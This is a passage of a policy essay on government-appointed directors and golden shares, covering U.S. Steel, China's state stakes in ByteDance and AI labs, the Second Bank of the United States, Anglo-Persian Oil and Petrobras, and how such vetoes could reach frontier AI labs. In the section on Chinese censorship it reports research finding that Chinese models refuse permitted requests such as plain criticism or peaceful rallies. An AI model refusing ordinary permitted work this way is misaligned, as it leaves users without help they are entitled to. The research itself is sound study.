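The clearest use of the golden share came before Shapiro joined the board. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November, although it would keep paying them. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick heard of the plan, he phoned the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said that he would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share, according to *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority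 at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

The company reversed its decision on September 19 and said it would supply the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). The company said its goal had been "to maintain flexibility".

No director played any part in this, because the Class G seat stayed empty for another two months. Clause (d) allows "temporary idling", and the company might have argued that this covered a plant with a fully paid workforce, but it gave way to the threat of a veto before anyone tested the point. Burritt also had other reasons to please the administration, since Trump had recently doubled tariffs on foreign steel, which helped U.S. Steel against its competitors.

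Lutnick apparently acted only after the company had told its workers about the plan. A government-appointed director who received the board papers could have warned him earlier, and the company might then have dropped the plan before the public heard of it. Without news reports, outsiders would not know that the government had intervened.

### The golden share in the 2026 union talks

The golden share was tested next when the United Steelworkers negotiated a new contract in the summer and fall of 2026. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), the law professor Alvin Velazquez said the share gave the union some protection that it would normally have had to bargain for. Trump could stop the company from moving jobs overseas, but not from moving them to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main worries. Velazquez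 thought the share would give the union significant leverage under a reliably pro-union president but was "a wild card" under any other.

The company's managers faced uncertainty too. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*, the employment lawyer Thomas Lenz warned that they might come to the talks without the authority to make a binding deal if the government could veto it later. Noah (2026) writes in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share also put Trump in a bind shortly before the midterms.

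U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers reached a tentative agreement on November 19, about two weeks after the elections. It covers more than 10,000 workers and includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionized sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). There seems to be no public report that Kimmitt vetoed anything during the talks or that Shapiro influenced them. The lack of reports is weak evidence that they did nothing, since the company no longer has public shareholders to inform and board discussions are private.

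Granite City could become an issue again in June 2027, when the company will no longer need consent to close the plant.

### The legal basis for government stakes

Trump approved the purchase under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which covers foreign takeovers. That section lets CFIUS "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to reduce a risk to national security. The law neither mentions golden shares nor rules them out.

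*Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a Harvard Law Review article, argues that a legal challenge would probably fail. Courts may not review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit required the government to notify affected companies, show them the unclassified evidence and let them respond. But the government can correct a breach of those rules by holding further proceedings, and the president may then reach the same decision.

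Section 721 would be of limited use against a US lab, because it applies only when a foreign investor is involved. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes other routes. Title III of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to support industrial production, was probably the basis for the Defense Department's stake in the mining company MP Materials. The administration probably relied on a law subsidizing chip factories for its stake in Intel. A 2018 law explicitly allows the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency, to buy minority stakes.

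The main general restriction is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which requires an agency to get specific permission from Congress before acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency". Harrell expects the government to argue that a minority stake does not count. The government's best protection is that few people are likely to sue. A company that has agreed to hand over shares will rarely challenge its own deal, even if it agreed under pressure, and a competitor or shareholder who sued would face procedural obstacles.

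Unlike a steelmaker, an AI lab might be able to challenge a golden share on free-speech grounds. *Tools of Statecraft* accepts that a golden share would be vulnerable if it required a company to give up a constitutional right, but finds no such condition at U.S. Steel. A veto over how a lab trains its chatbot to answer political questions might restrict the lab's freedom of speech, but courts have not settled how far that freedom covers a model's training. The California ruling for Anthropic concerned punishment for the company's own public statements.

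### The case for the golden share

Supporters can point out that the consent clause covers a limited list of subjects, so Trump cannot use it to choose the chief executive or approve the annual budget. The main terms are also public, as are the names of the director and the official who holds the vetoes. The public knows much less about the government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

Many of the terms are also less unusual than they look. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment, told S&P Global that the deal was unique, "although probably not as much so as people think". CFIUS had already required some companies to keep operations in the United States or accept a government-approved director.

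*Tools of Statecraft* also prefers the share's flexibility to the fixed rules of an ordinary security agreement. A company that wants to close a plant can try to persuade the government that closure is sensible, which a flat ban would not allow. The Granite City case also fits the deal's stated purpose fairly well, because U.S. Steel had argued that it needed the sale to keep its plants open, and the government held it to that within months.

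The same flexibility creates a risk of abuse. Under a consent rule, the president can approve a plant closure in return for a favor or refuse one as punishment, which a flat ban would not allow. Critics also doubt the security rationale. Trade analyst Scott Lincicome, quoted by Techdirt, says the US military needs only a "tiny amount" of domestic steel and buys none from U.S. Steel. Advanced AI is much more closely tied to national security, so a similar share in an AI lab would be easier to justify and its misuse harder to recognize.

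### The same vetoes at an AI lab

Three of the steel clauses could be adapted to an AI lab with few changes.

| Steel clause | Version for an AI lab | Possible use by a president |
|---|---|---|
| f: no material acquisition of a US competitor | No release of a new frontier model | Delay a model until after an election |
| j: no material change to raw materials, unless meant to benefit the company | No material change to a released model's training data or written principles, with the same exception | Keep a model that favors the ruling party |
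| d: no closing or idling of a plant before a set date, except temporarily | No ending or restricting of service to a listed customer before a set date, except temporarily | Keep an agency supplied after it breaks the lab's rules |

The veto over releases would be the strongest power. Unlike the voluntary 30-day arrangement of June 2026, a clause like U.S. Steel's would make the lab wait for written consent, with no deadline. A lab could lose its lead over competitors if a release were delayed by a few months, so a president could ask for a great deal in return for a signature, including changes to the model itself. The veto would be useless once a lab had published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because even if a court declared the release void, nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

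A veto over retraining would let the president preserve a model's existing behavior. Suppose a lab found that its chatbot was unusually favorable to the president and wanted to correct it. The president could refuse consent. The lab could reply that the correction would benefit its customers, which is an exception in the steel charter, and the two sides would then argue over what counts as a benefit. The president could not use the veto to order a new bias, but could block other changes until the lab agreed to add one.

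In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the customer veto would not have removed the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because they were already in place and the veto would have barred only new restrictions. But if Anthropic had later discovered an abuse and wanted to stop serving the agency responsible, it would have needed the president's permission. The veto could keep a lab from dropping customers, but it could not force the lab to cut off a newspaper or a political rival's campaign.

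Clause (e) would remove that limit. If a lab needed consent to depart from the Commerce Department's "recommendations" on training, release or access, officials could use those recommendations to tell it what to do. Such a clause would give a president more control than the other three combined, and would be easy to miss in a long list of vetoes.

A director like Shapiro could learn which release the lab most needed and how long it could wait, which would help the president decide what to demand in exchange for consent.

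## Chinese state directors at internet and AI companies

In China, a state-appointed director can hold powers over content that the rest of the board cannot override. Trump's director at U.S. Steel, by contrast, has only a vote, and another official exercises the vetoes. The Chinese powers come with special management shares, in which a state-backed investor buys about 1% of one of a company's main operating units and gets a board seat, often with a say over content. State investors hold such stakes in units of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which run some of China's largest apps and develop advanced AI models.

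### From privatization to licensing

Xi Jinping's 2013 reform agenda included golden shares as a way to reduce the state's role in the economy. The state would sell its majority holdings in media and other companies but keep some control, much as Britain had done in the 1980s. According to *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Wei, 2023), officials later used the idea for nearly the opposite purpose, taking stakes in companies that private founders had built. From 2016, they discussed offering online media companies licenses to expand in return for stakes.

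That year the media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a January 2023 Financial Times report republished by the NZ Herald. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, ordered online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024).

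The CAC is also an investor. It set up the China Internet Investment Fund with the finance ministry, and the fund buys the stakes through subsidiaries for very little money. One subsidiary, which the fund owned jointly with two other state bodies, paid 2 million yuan (about $310,000) for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The price was 1% of the unit's registered capital, the sum its owners had formally committed to it, and was unrelated to the value of the business.

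Companies sell at this price because they need the licenses. ByteDance told Wei that its unit had to accept a special management share to get licenses for its social media apps.

### The director at ByteDance

The purchase of a 1% stake in a ByteDance unit closed on April 30, 2021. The buyer's three owners were the Cyberspace Administration of China's fund, the party-controlled national broadcaster and the Beijing city government's investment arm, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). The buyer gained the right to name one of the unit's three directors and chose Wu Shugang.

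The CAC's choice, Wu, had run its division that supervises online commentary and had toured companies to lead study sessions on the party and Xi. About a decade earlier, he had posted on Weibo, a Chinese equivalent of Twitter, that he wanted to cut off the "dog head" of Chinese liberals.

The Financial Times saw the unit's charter and bylaws. The charter gives Wu a say on strategy, investment, mergers and the distribution of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, and they will usually agree with each other because both answer to ByteDance.

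The bylaws give Wu powers he can use without winning a vote. The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, the title that Chinese internet companies give their chief censor. He can chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and can call a board meeting at any time. People close to the unit told Wei that the CAC's director could also veto content on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and on other apps.

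Sayari names the editor-in-chief as Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of ByteDance's Communist Party committee. The regulator's director could therefore veto the choice of who ran censorship, a job already held by the party's senior representative in the company.

ByteDance says the arrangement is confined to China. It told the Financial Times that the unit held the licenses for Douyin and the news app Toutiao and had no "ownership, visibility or input" in global operations. In 2022 the company removed "ByteDance" from the unit's name, partly to distance Wu from its products abroad.

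People involved in policy discussions gave Wei a different account. They said the government bought the stake partly to get a say over TikTok's recommendation algorithm, after Trump had tried in his first term to make ByteDance sell the app's US business. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a director of the Chinese unit has no formal authority over TikTok but might hear about a planned sale early enough for the government to stop it.

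All of this evidence concerns what the director is allowed to do. Neither the company documents nor the anonymous accounts describe a video Wu had removed, a candidate for editor-in-chief he rejected or a vote he changed. He may have used his powers often, or he may have rarely needed them because managers who know he can reject an editor will probably propose one he likes.

### Weibo, Alibaba and the other stakes

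A year earlier, in April 2020, a subsidiary of the CAC's fund took 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology, a Weibo unit, with the right to name one of its three directors (Yang and Goh, 2021). Weibo described the investor as "a third-party minority stake holder" in its Hong Kong listing document (HKEXnews, 2021). Four employees of Weibo and its parent held the other 99%. Beijing Weimeng is important because it holds licenses that Weibo needs to operate.

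State entities took stakes in two Alibaba units. The CAC's fund bought 1% of a digital media business in Guangzhou around the start of 2023, and two people involved told the Financial Times that the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. The Guangzhou unit's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. The state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of Alibaba's video business in Shanghai and put an executive, Jin Jun, on its board, according to Asia Fund Managers.

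Sayari found the names of the same two probable Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) officials in the records of several subsidiaries that hold the state's stakes, including those for Weibo and Tencent. A single matching name would be weak evidence of someone's identity, but the same pair is less likely to recur across companies by chance. If Sayari is right, a few officials oversee the state's holdings in competing companies and could compare what each company's state-appointed director reports.

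State directors' rights seem to vary between companies. Kuaishou, a video app in which Beijing's city broadcaster holds 1%, said in 2022 that the broadcaster had no veto over its business. The ByteDance bylaws therefore don't reliably show what state directors at other companies can do.

### State investors at AI developers

Doubao is ByteDance's main family of AI models and powers its chatbot. Months before the chatbot's release in 2023, the Financial Times reported that Wu's powers covered the company's media platforms in China. Whether those powers extend to Doubao depends on which ByteDance unit runs it and whether a chatbot counts as a media platform. They would more plausibly cover AI answers inside Douyin or Toutiao.

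The newer Chinese labs have taken state money in other ways. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) listed the shareholders of their Chinese operating companies as of August 6, 2026, and traced each fund back to its owners.

| Developer | State ownership | Director named by a state investor |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 1% of its main Chinese unit | Yes, at that unit |
| Alibaba | 1% of each of two media units | Yes, at the video unit, and probably at the other |
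| DeepSeek | 0.28% in August, with more state investors in November | None reported |
| Moonshot | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships | Not established |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Not established |
| MiniMax | No figure from WireScreen | Not established |

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself and kept control, though some had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. A national AI fund bought 0.28% of the company. On the terms WireScreen describes, the commercial investors accepted shares without votes, so the government's holding was the only outside stake that could vote. It could not have outvoted Liang, who held 81.6%, but it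 gave the state a right that Tencent, a much larger investor, did not get.

Two state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, joined the second round in November through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the partnership's money, equivalent to roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek. Neither Yicai Global nor WireScreen reports a board seat for any state investor, but this is weak evidence that none has one, because DeepSeek has published few details of either round.

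Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has the largest measured state share of the four labs. Eighteen government bodies own parts of it, led by the national pension fund with 7.4%, but none appears among its 13 direct shareholders. They hold their stakes through several layers of funds, which looks more like ordinary investment than like the CAC's purchase at ByteDance.

The size of a state investor's stake doesn't show whether it can name directors. At ByteDance, a 1% stake in a subsidiary came with a board seat. WireScreen traced shareholdings but not board seats, so it is still unclear whether a state investor has a seat at Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must publish their directors' names, but the names alone don't show who proposed each director.

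### Censorship without a state director

The Chinese government has ways to control what a model produces besides appointing directors. Jeffrey Towson, a former professor at Peking University, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the state's 1% stake in ByteDance "doesn't change much", because the state can control Chinese media without owning any of it.

The Chinese government controls AI services mainly through rules that the CAC and other agencies issued in 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice, companies complete the filing before they open a chatbot to the public, so the CAC can delay a release without having a vote on the company's board.

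Party committees also give the state a presence inside companies. By 2022 about 37% of the companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen had written a role for the party committee into their charters, up from 6% in 2018, according to research by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt that Wei cites.

DeepSeek is the best test of whether censorship needs a state director, because it was censoring political topics while Liang's own hedge fund was still paying for it. In February and March 2025, more than a year before DeepSeek's first outside investment, researchers asked its R1 model in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

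In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined which requests AI models refuse. They tested ten models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. In one experiment, they changed only whether a political request was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China.

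A second experiment varied whether the request would help people organize and whether it favored the government. Whether it would help people organize had more effect on refusals, and the Chinese models tended to refuse even requests to help with peaceful rallies in support of the government. Earlier research had found the same priority in China's social media censorship, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organize.

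The models also refused some plain criticism that posed no such risk, although they could distinguish it from criticism that did. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies have a commercial reason to refuse more than the state would, because a company that lets a forbidden answer through may be punished, while one that refuses too much loses little. Companies would have this incentive even without pressure from a state director.

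These experiments cannot isolate the effect of the 2023 rules, because Chinese models also differ from US ones in their training data and design. They also do not show that a state director adds nothing, since DeepSeek's record shows only that a lab will censor without one. A better test would compare one company's models before and after a state director joined. This is not possible at ByteDance, because Wu joined two years before Doubao was released.

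A board seat probably matters most for decisions that content rules do not cover, such as who runs censorship or whether to sell an algorithm abroad. It also lets officials see inside the company. Ivan Platonov, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Nikkei Asia that new technology companies were "a black box" to the Chinese state and that apps as large as Douyin needed supervision from within.

### When the regulator names the director

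The Communist Party controls the CAC, which regulates ByteDance's content, chose Wu as a director and controls the fund that bought into the company. Wu's fellow directors know that the CAC can create problems with the unit's licenses, so his opinion influences them even when they can outvote him. If Wu used his position improperly, the company would have to complain to the CAC or the party.

Directors from separate state offices are also likely to want similar things because they all serve the same ruling party, though a finance ministry's director might push more for profit and a broadcaster's for favorable coverage. The closest US equivalent would be a director from the Commerce Department, which made Anthropic withdraw two models. The other directors would have reason to listen to someone from a department with that power, though a US lab can at least take the department to court.

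Chinese companies seem to care which state body appoints the director. In early 2023 Tencent was pressing for a state investor from Shenzhen, its home city, to take its special management share instead of the CAC's fund in Beijing, a person close to the company told the Financial Times. Executives at the video site Bilibili wanted a Shanghai investor for the same role. A local government that depends on a company for jobs and taxes might well be a more lenient shareholder than the national censor. Tencent did not get its way, and that October a subsidiary of the CAC's fund bought 1% of a Tencent unit for 600,000 yuan, as The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit* reported.

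## Government directors at the Second Bank of the United States and Anglo-Persian Oil

The Second Bank of the United States and Anglo-Persian Oil also had government-appointed directors, but unlike China's ByteDance, they operated in countries where legislatures and newspapers could resist the executive. In 1833 President Andrew Jackson used the government's directors at the Second Bank as informants in a campaign against the bank. From 1914 the British government had two directors with a veto at Anglo-Persian Oil, which later became BP, but ministers mostly left the company alone.

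### Five seats out of 25

Congress gave the Second Bank a twenty-year charter in 1816. The bank held the federal government's deposits, made its payments and lent to businesses and individuals, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Second Bank of the United States*. The government supplied $7 million of the bank's $35 million capital, and private shareholders supplied the rest.

The president appointed five of the 25 directors, so the government's share of the seats matched its share of the bank's capital. The charter, reproduced in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Charter der Second Bank of the United States, 1816*, required the Senate to confirm them. They served one-year terms without pay. No more than three could live in the same state, and the president could reappoint at most four of the five for the following year.

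The charter gave the president "alone" the "power to remove" the directors he had appointed. It listed no grounds for removal, so he could remove them at will, without the consent of the Senate or the bank. The Supreme Court has since cited the early national banks as a precedent in a dispute over presidential removals.

The government's directors held five of the 25 votes on the Second Bank's board, a larger share than one in seven. If the five voted together and the other 20 each voted at random, the five would decide the outcome about 74% of the time, because they could tip any split among the others from 8–12 to 12–8. The other 20 did not vote at random, however, and Economic Historian's *The Second Bank of the United States* describes them as mostly close associates of Nicholas Biddle, who ran the bank. Biddle controlled more than 30% of the shareholder votes for directors and sat on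 all but one of the bank's committees.

### How Jackson used the directors in 1833

Jackson believed the bank was unconstitutional. He vetoed a bill to renew its charter in July 1832, made the veto an issue in that year's election and won. In December he asked whether federal money was safe at the bank. The House of Representatives investigated and on March 2, 1833, sided with the bank by 109 votes to 46, according to Chest of Books' *History Of Second Bank*.

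Jackson could have the money moved without Congress's permission, because the charter let the Treasury secretary place federal deposits elsewhere at any time, as long as the secretary then gave Congress the reasons. But Jackson lacked reasons that would be convincing after the House vote.

By then the bank had begun to shut out the government's directors. At the start of 1833 it left all five off every committee. It later put some of them on committees, but never on the exchange committee, whose members Biddle chose. That committee traded bills of exchange (written orders to pay money, often in another city or country) and approved some loans.

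Jackson asked the directors what was going on. Three of them replied in April that the exchange committee had taken over lending decisions that belonged to the board, and that directors who might have stopped a doubtful loan had lost their chance to vote on it.

Directors Henry Gilpin, John Sullivan, Peter Wager and Hugh McElderry sent a second report in August. Jackson had asked about the bank's expenses, and they looked only at spending that might influence elections, because his letter suggested that this was what he wanted to know. They found it under "stationery and printing". The bank had spent $3,766 on that item in the second half of 1829, which they took to be the normal level, and $29,980 in the first half of 1831.

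The total for 1831 and 1832 was more than $80,000. Much of it paid for pamphlets, newspapers and reprinted speeches that defended the bank or attacked Jackson's veto. One bill covered 63,000 copies of a speech by Senator Daniel Webster and several congressional reports. Another $20,000 or so had been spent under two board resolutions that let Biddle publicize the bank's case, with no record of who received the money or what they did for it.

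The four directors asked the board to order a full account and to cancel the resolutions. Only one other director voted with them. The majority declared its confidence in Biddle's "wisdom and integrity" and asked him to carry on. The four then told Jackson that he would probably need to send his own agent to learn more.

On September 18 Jackson read his cabinet a long paper on the bank, reprinted in *A Compilation of the Messages and Papers of the Presidents* (Richardson, 1902). He called the bank a "vast electioneering engine" and wrote that, with the government directors' "official report" before him, he would feel almost like an accomplice if he did nothing. He also charged the bank with excluding the directors from committees. He argued that House members would have voted differently if they had known what he had learned since.

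The Treasury secretary, William Duane, objected to moving the deposits, and Jackson dismissed him on September 23. Three days later his replacement, Roger Taney, ordered that future federal deposits go to selected state banks. Taney attached both of the directors' reports when he explained the decision to Congress in December.

The directors put their own case to Congress in *Memorial of Henry D. Gilpin, John T. Sullivan and Peter Wager* (1833), which McElderry also signed. The bank's supporters controlled the Senate, and in 1834 they refused to confirm the four for another year. Jackson renominated them, and the Senate rejected them again. Only the president could remove a director in the middle of a term, but terms lasted a year, so the Senate could also get rid of one by refusing to confirm him again. Their successors would have seen that the Senate had punished the four for reporting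 to the president.

### Oversight or ammunition

The reports probably did not change Jackson's mind. He had vetoed the new charter a year before he received them, and he told his cabinet that the old charter's expiry in 1836 was reason enough to move the government's money, whatever the bank had done. But the reports gave him evidence he could use in public. They quoted the board's minutes and accounts, which he would otherwise have had to fight the bank to get.

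The bank's directors thought the dispute was political. In a reply that The Spectator summarized in January 1834, they said that soon after Jackson first won office, they had received a hint to take the new administration's political views into account. They believed Jackson was attacking the bank because they had refused.

The Senate Committee on Finance also defended the bank, in December 1834. It traced the exchange committee back to July 1817, when the government's directors at the time voted to create it. Any director could read the exchange committee's books, and the record of its domestic business was available to the board every day it considered loans. The senators found no concealment. They also defended Biddle's choice of members, because the exchange committee had lost very little money.

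Each side had a partisan interest, but their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Taney complained that a few people could make a loan before most directors knew about it, and a director who learns of a loan afterward cannot vote against it. The small losses show that Biddle's committee chose its borrowers well, but the government's directors had not complained about the choice of borrowers. The senators' evidence on access to the books also came partly from two government directors serving in 1834, after a year of public criticism of the bank's secrecy.

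I think the four directors were doing their job when they reported the bank's spending, as any honest overseer would have. The bank held public money, a fifth of its capital was public, and its chief was spending thousands of dollars on political literature without receipts. But the directors looked only into matters the president had pointed to, and he wanted to destroy the bank, so their report was also a political weapon.

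### The veto at Anglo-Persian and the Bradbury letter

The British government bought shares in Anglo-Persian because the Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil and wanted a secure supply. Under an agreement of May 20, 1914, the government invested £2.2 million, including £2 million in ordinary shares that gave it a majority. The Spectator (1914) reported that the government's two directors would have "a power of veto on all decisions taken by the board".

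The Treasury appointed both directors and chose one of them to represent the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy. The government did not claim that they were independent. In 1922 the chancellor of the exchequer, Robert Horne, told Parliament that the directors consulted the Treasury or the Admiralty "when they require instructions" (Hansard, 1922).

A veto over everything would have alarmed the other shareholders, so the Treasury sent the company a letter on the day of the agreement. John Bradbury, a senior Treasury official, signed it. Hansard (1929) contains the full text, in which the government undertook to use the veto only on "matters of general policy". It gave four examples:

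- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the business or a change in its status
- new drilling and the location of wells
- sales of crude or fuel oil to foreigners, and unusual long-term sales to anyone else that might endanger the navy's supply

The letter gave the company less protection than this list suggests. It introduced the examples with "such as", so the government could add others, and the Treasury refused to make any binding agreement. The other directors could appeal a government director's veto, but only to the Treasury and the Admiralty. An appeal would protect the company from one overzealous director but would be little help if a minister had ordered the veto.

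Anglo-Persian also could not keep the government's directors off its committees, as Biddle had, because its articles of association, the company's basic rules, put them on every one. The Treasury expected that one of them would usually be enough at a committee meeting and that sometimes neither would need to come.

The letter remained unpublished for 15 years. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin released it in March 1929, when critics wanted the government to make the company cut petrol prices. He cited its assurance as a reason not to intervene, which gave him a respectable way to refuse a popular demand. This was an easy case, because officials had compared prices and found that British drivers were paying no more than the world rate.

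*Caught in Transition* (Kuiken 2014) finds that the government "never exercised" the veto and that BP ran in practice as a private company. In a second letter, in 1951, the Treasury confirmed that ministers would stay out of daily business. As at ByteDance, the unused veto might still have influenced what managers proposed.

The government's seats on BP's board do not seem to have made it well informed. Ministries got most of their technical data on oil from BP and from Shell, where the British state had no directors. From 1959 civil servants held secret monthly meetings, code-named "tea parties", with the leaders of both companies. In January 1973 a cabinet committee concluded that the government would need to hire highly skilled staff before it could direct oil policy in detail, and that even then its judgment might be no better than the companies'.

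### Edward Heath and BP in 1973

An oil crisis tested the government's restraint that October. During the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, the Persian Gulf oil states raised their price by 70%, and Arab producers began cutting output every month. Prime Minister Edward Heath was also in a pay dispute with Britain's coal miners, so he had little other fuel to fall back on.

Arab governments had classed Britain as "friendly" and meant it to receive its usual supply. But the oil companies had contracts all over the world and chose to spread the shortage evenly among their customers, a policy known as "equal misery". Heath's officials had advised him not to ask for special treatment, warning on October 12 that it would damage BP and Shell as international companies and might lead other countries to retaliate.

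Heath asked anyway, inviting Eric Drake, the chairman of BP, and Frank McFadzean of Shell to Chequers, his official country house, on October 21. *Empires of Energy* (Kuiken 2013) describes the meeting from the official note. Heath pointed out that the two companies handled many times more oil than Britain needed and asked whether they could meet all its reasonable needs. The chairmen said they could only if the government invoked force majeure, a legal step that would release them from their contracts with other customers. Heath refused because everyone would then know that Britain had put itself first.

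Drake later gave his own version to the journalist Anthony Sampson. In Sampson's account in *The Reckoning*, Heath angrily reminded Drake that the government owned half of BP. Drake, who had taken legal advice, replied that he would need written instructions specifying which countries should go short of oil, and Heath backed down.

The official note and Drake's memory differ on the exact demand, but in both accounts the company asked the prime minister to take formal responsibility and he would not. He may still have got some of what he wanted. The historian Charles More, whom Kuiken cites, found that BP diverted some oil to Britain at the worst point of the crisis, against its own commercial judgment.

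The government's two directors play no part in either account of the meeting. Heath went straight to the chairman, much as Howard Lutnick phoned U.S. Steel's chief executive about Granite City. The directors could have done little to help him, because a veto can stop a board from approving a new sale, but Heath wanted tankers to change course, which was a matter for managers working under existing contracts. Shell, which had no government directors, gave the same answer as BP.

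### Why Jackson used his directors and British ministers held back

Removal power explains little of the difference. Jackson could dismiss his directors at will, but there is no sign that he threatened to, and the four seem to have helped him willingly. British ministers had at least as much control over the two Anglo-Persian directors, who took instructions openly. Bradbury's letter set no grounds for dismissing them, and the department that appointed them could presumably replace them.

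The written limit on the veto looks more important, since the Second Bank's charter had nothing like it. The limit helped Baldwin in 1929. It would not have ruled out what Heath wanted in 1973, because Bradbury's list of subjects on which the veto could be used included sales of oil to foreigners. Heath held back because he would have had to give an order that other governments could read. Requiring a leader to act openly may therefore be a more effective limit than restricting the subjects a veto can cover.

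The Second Bank had the power to exclude its government directors and used it, but it was no safer from politicians than Anglo-Persian, which had to admit its government directors everywhere. The bank probably excluded its directors because Jackson was already hostile, but doing so gave him another accusation and made the bank look as though it had something to hide.

The remaining explanation, the political stakes, fits the evidence best. Jackson had fought an election over the bank, and the bank had spent money to defeat him. By contrast, for most of the twentieth century, British governments of both parties wanted the oil company to do well. Its foreign sales helped the country's balance of payments, and officials thought it could deal with Middle Eastern rulers more easily if it did not look like an arm of the state. The best evidence comes from BP. The veto and the promise to limit it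 had been in place since 1914, but when a fuel shortage threatened his government, Prime Minister Heath abandoned decades of restraint within days.

Each leader's aim also affected how far he got. Jackson wanted to take the government's business away from the bank, which required only evidence and a willing Treasury secretary. Heath needed the cooperation of BP's managers because he wanted the company to do something for him. Two companies, 140 years apart, are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that government-appointed directors are more useful to a leader who wants to punish a company than to one who wants to run it.

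### Informants and closed committees at an AI lab

The government directors of the Second Bank lost every important vote but still did the bank great harm, because they could read its books. A government director at a frontier AI lab could harm it in the same way. If the lab's board approved money for a campaign against an AI bill, or heard that a model had failed a safety test shortly before release, the director could report this to the president. A president who already disliked the lab could then cite the report as the reason for cancelling its contracts.

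Such a report might also help the president in court. A director's account that quoted the board's minutes would have been much harder to dismiss than the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic, even if the president had decided months earlier and looked for a reason afterward.

The value of a government director's information depends on whether the director and the government can understand it. Jackson's directors looked for printing bills, which anyone can understand. The British ministries had two directors at BP and still relied on the oil companies to explain the market. A president could use almost any loyal director to find evidence of political spending, but to learn whether a lab's safety tests were sound, he or she would need a director with technical skill and a department with experts.

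A lab could protect itself as Biddle did, by keeping the government's director off its important committees. OpenAI's independence rules might exclude such a director from some committees without anyone intending it. If the lab also closed its safety committee to the director, the president would learn less about unreleased models and staff disputes.

But the lab would also shut out an honest director. A public director on OpenAI's safety committee might have asked why the company was so slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. Outsiders would not know whether the lab had closed the committee to keep out a president's informant or to hide its mistakes. Biddle's critics assumed he was hiding something, and they were partly right about the printing bills.

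One of the government's later directors at the bank, a Mr. Macalaster, suggested a compromise to the senators in 1834. Every director would serve on the exchange committee for a month in turn, and one experienced member would always stay on. A similar rotation at an AI lab would let a public director see the safety committee's work without a permanent seat, although a month might be long enough to learn a secret that a president wanted.

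Another remedy would be to require a lab's public director to send every report to Congress and the rest of the board on the same day as to the president. The lab could then answer any charges before the president acted on them. Jackson had the August report for about a month before he used it with his cabinet, and Taney did not send it to Congress until December, when the deposits were already going elsewhere. The drawback of sharing the reports more widely is that more people would know the lab's secrets, and some of them would have political aims of their own.

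## Petrobras and Brazil's law on who may be appointed

Brazil's government controls its national oil company, Petrobras, by electing most of the board. After a corruption scandal at Petrobras, Congress passed a law in 2016 that restricts whom the government may appoint to state companies. The law has kept some politicians out, or at least delayed them, but two presidents from rival parties have still replaced chief executives who displeased them.

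### How a president changes the chief executive

The state owns most of Petrobras's voting shares, though private investors own most of its shares overall. In April 2026 shareholders filled eight of the board's 11 seats by cumulative voting, in which each share carries one vote per seat and its owner can give all those votes to one candidate (Petrobras, 2026). Minority holders of common shares, holders of preferred shares and the employees each elected one more director. The government ended up with six seats, other investors with four and the employees with one, as Particle News' *Petrobras Shareholders Elect Guilherme Mello to Lead Board* reported.

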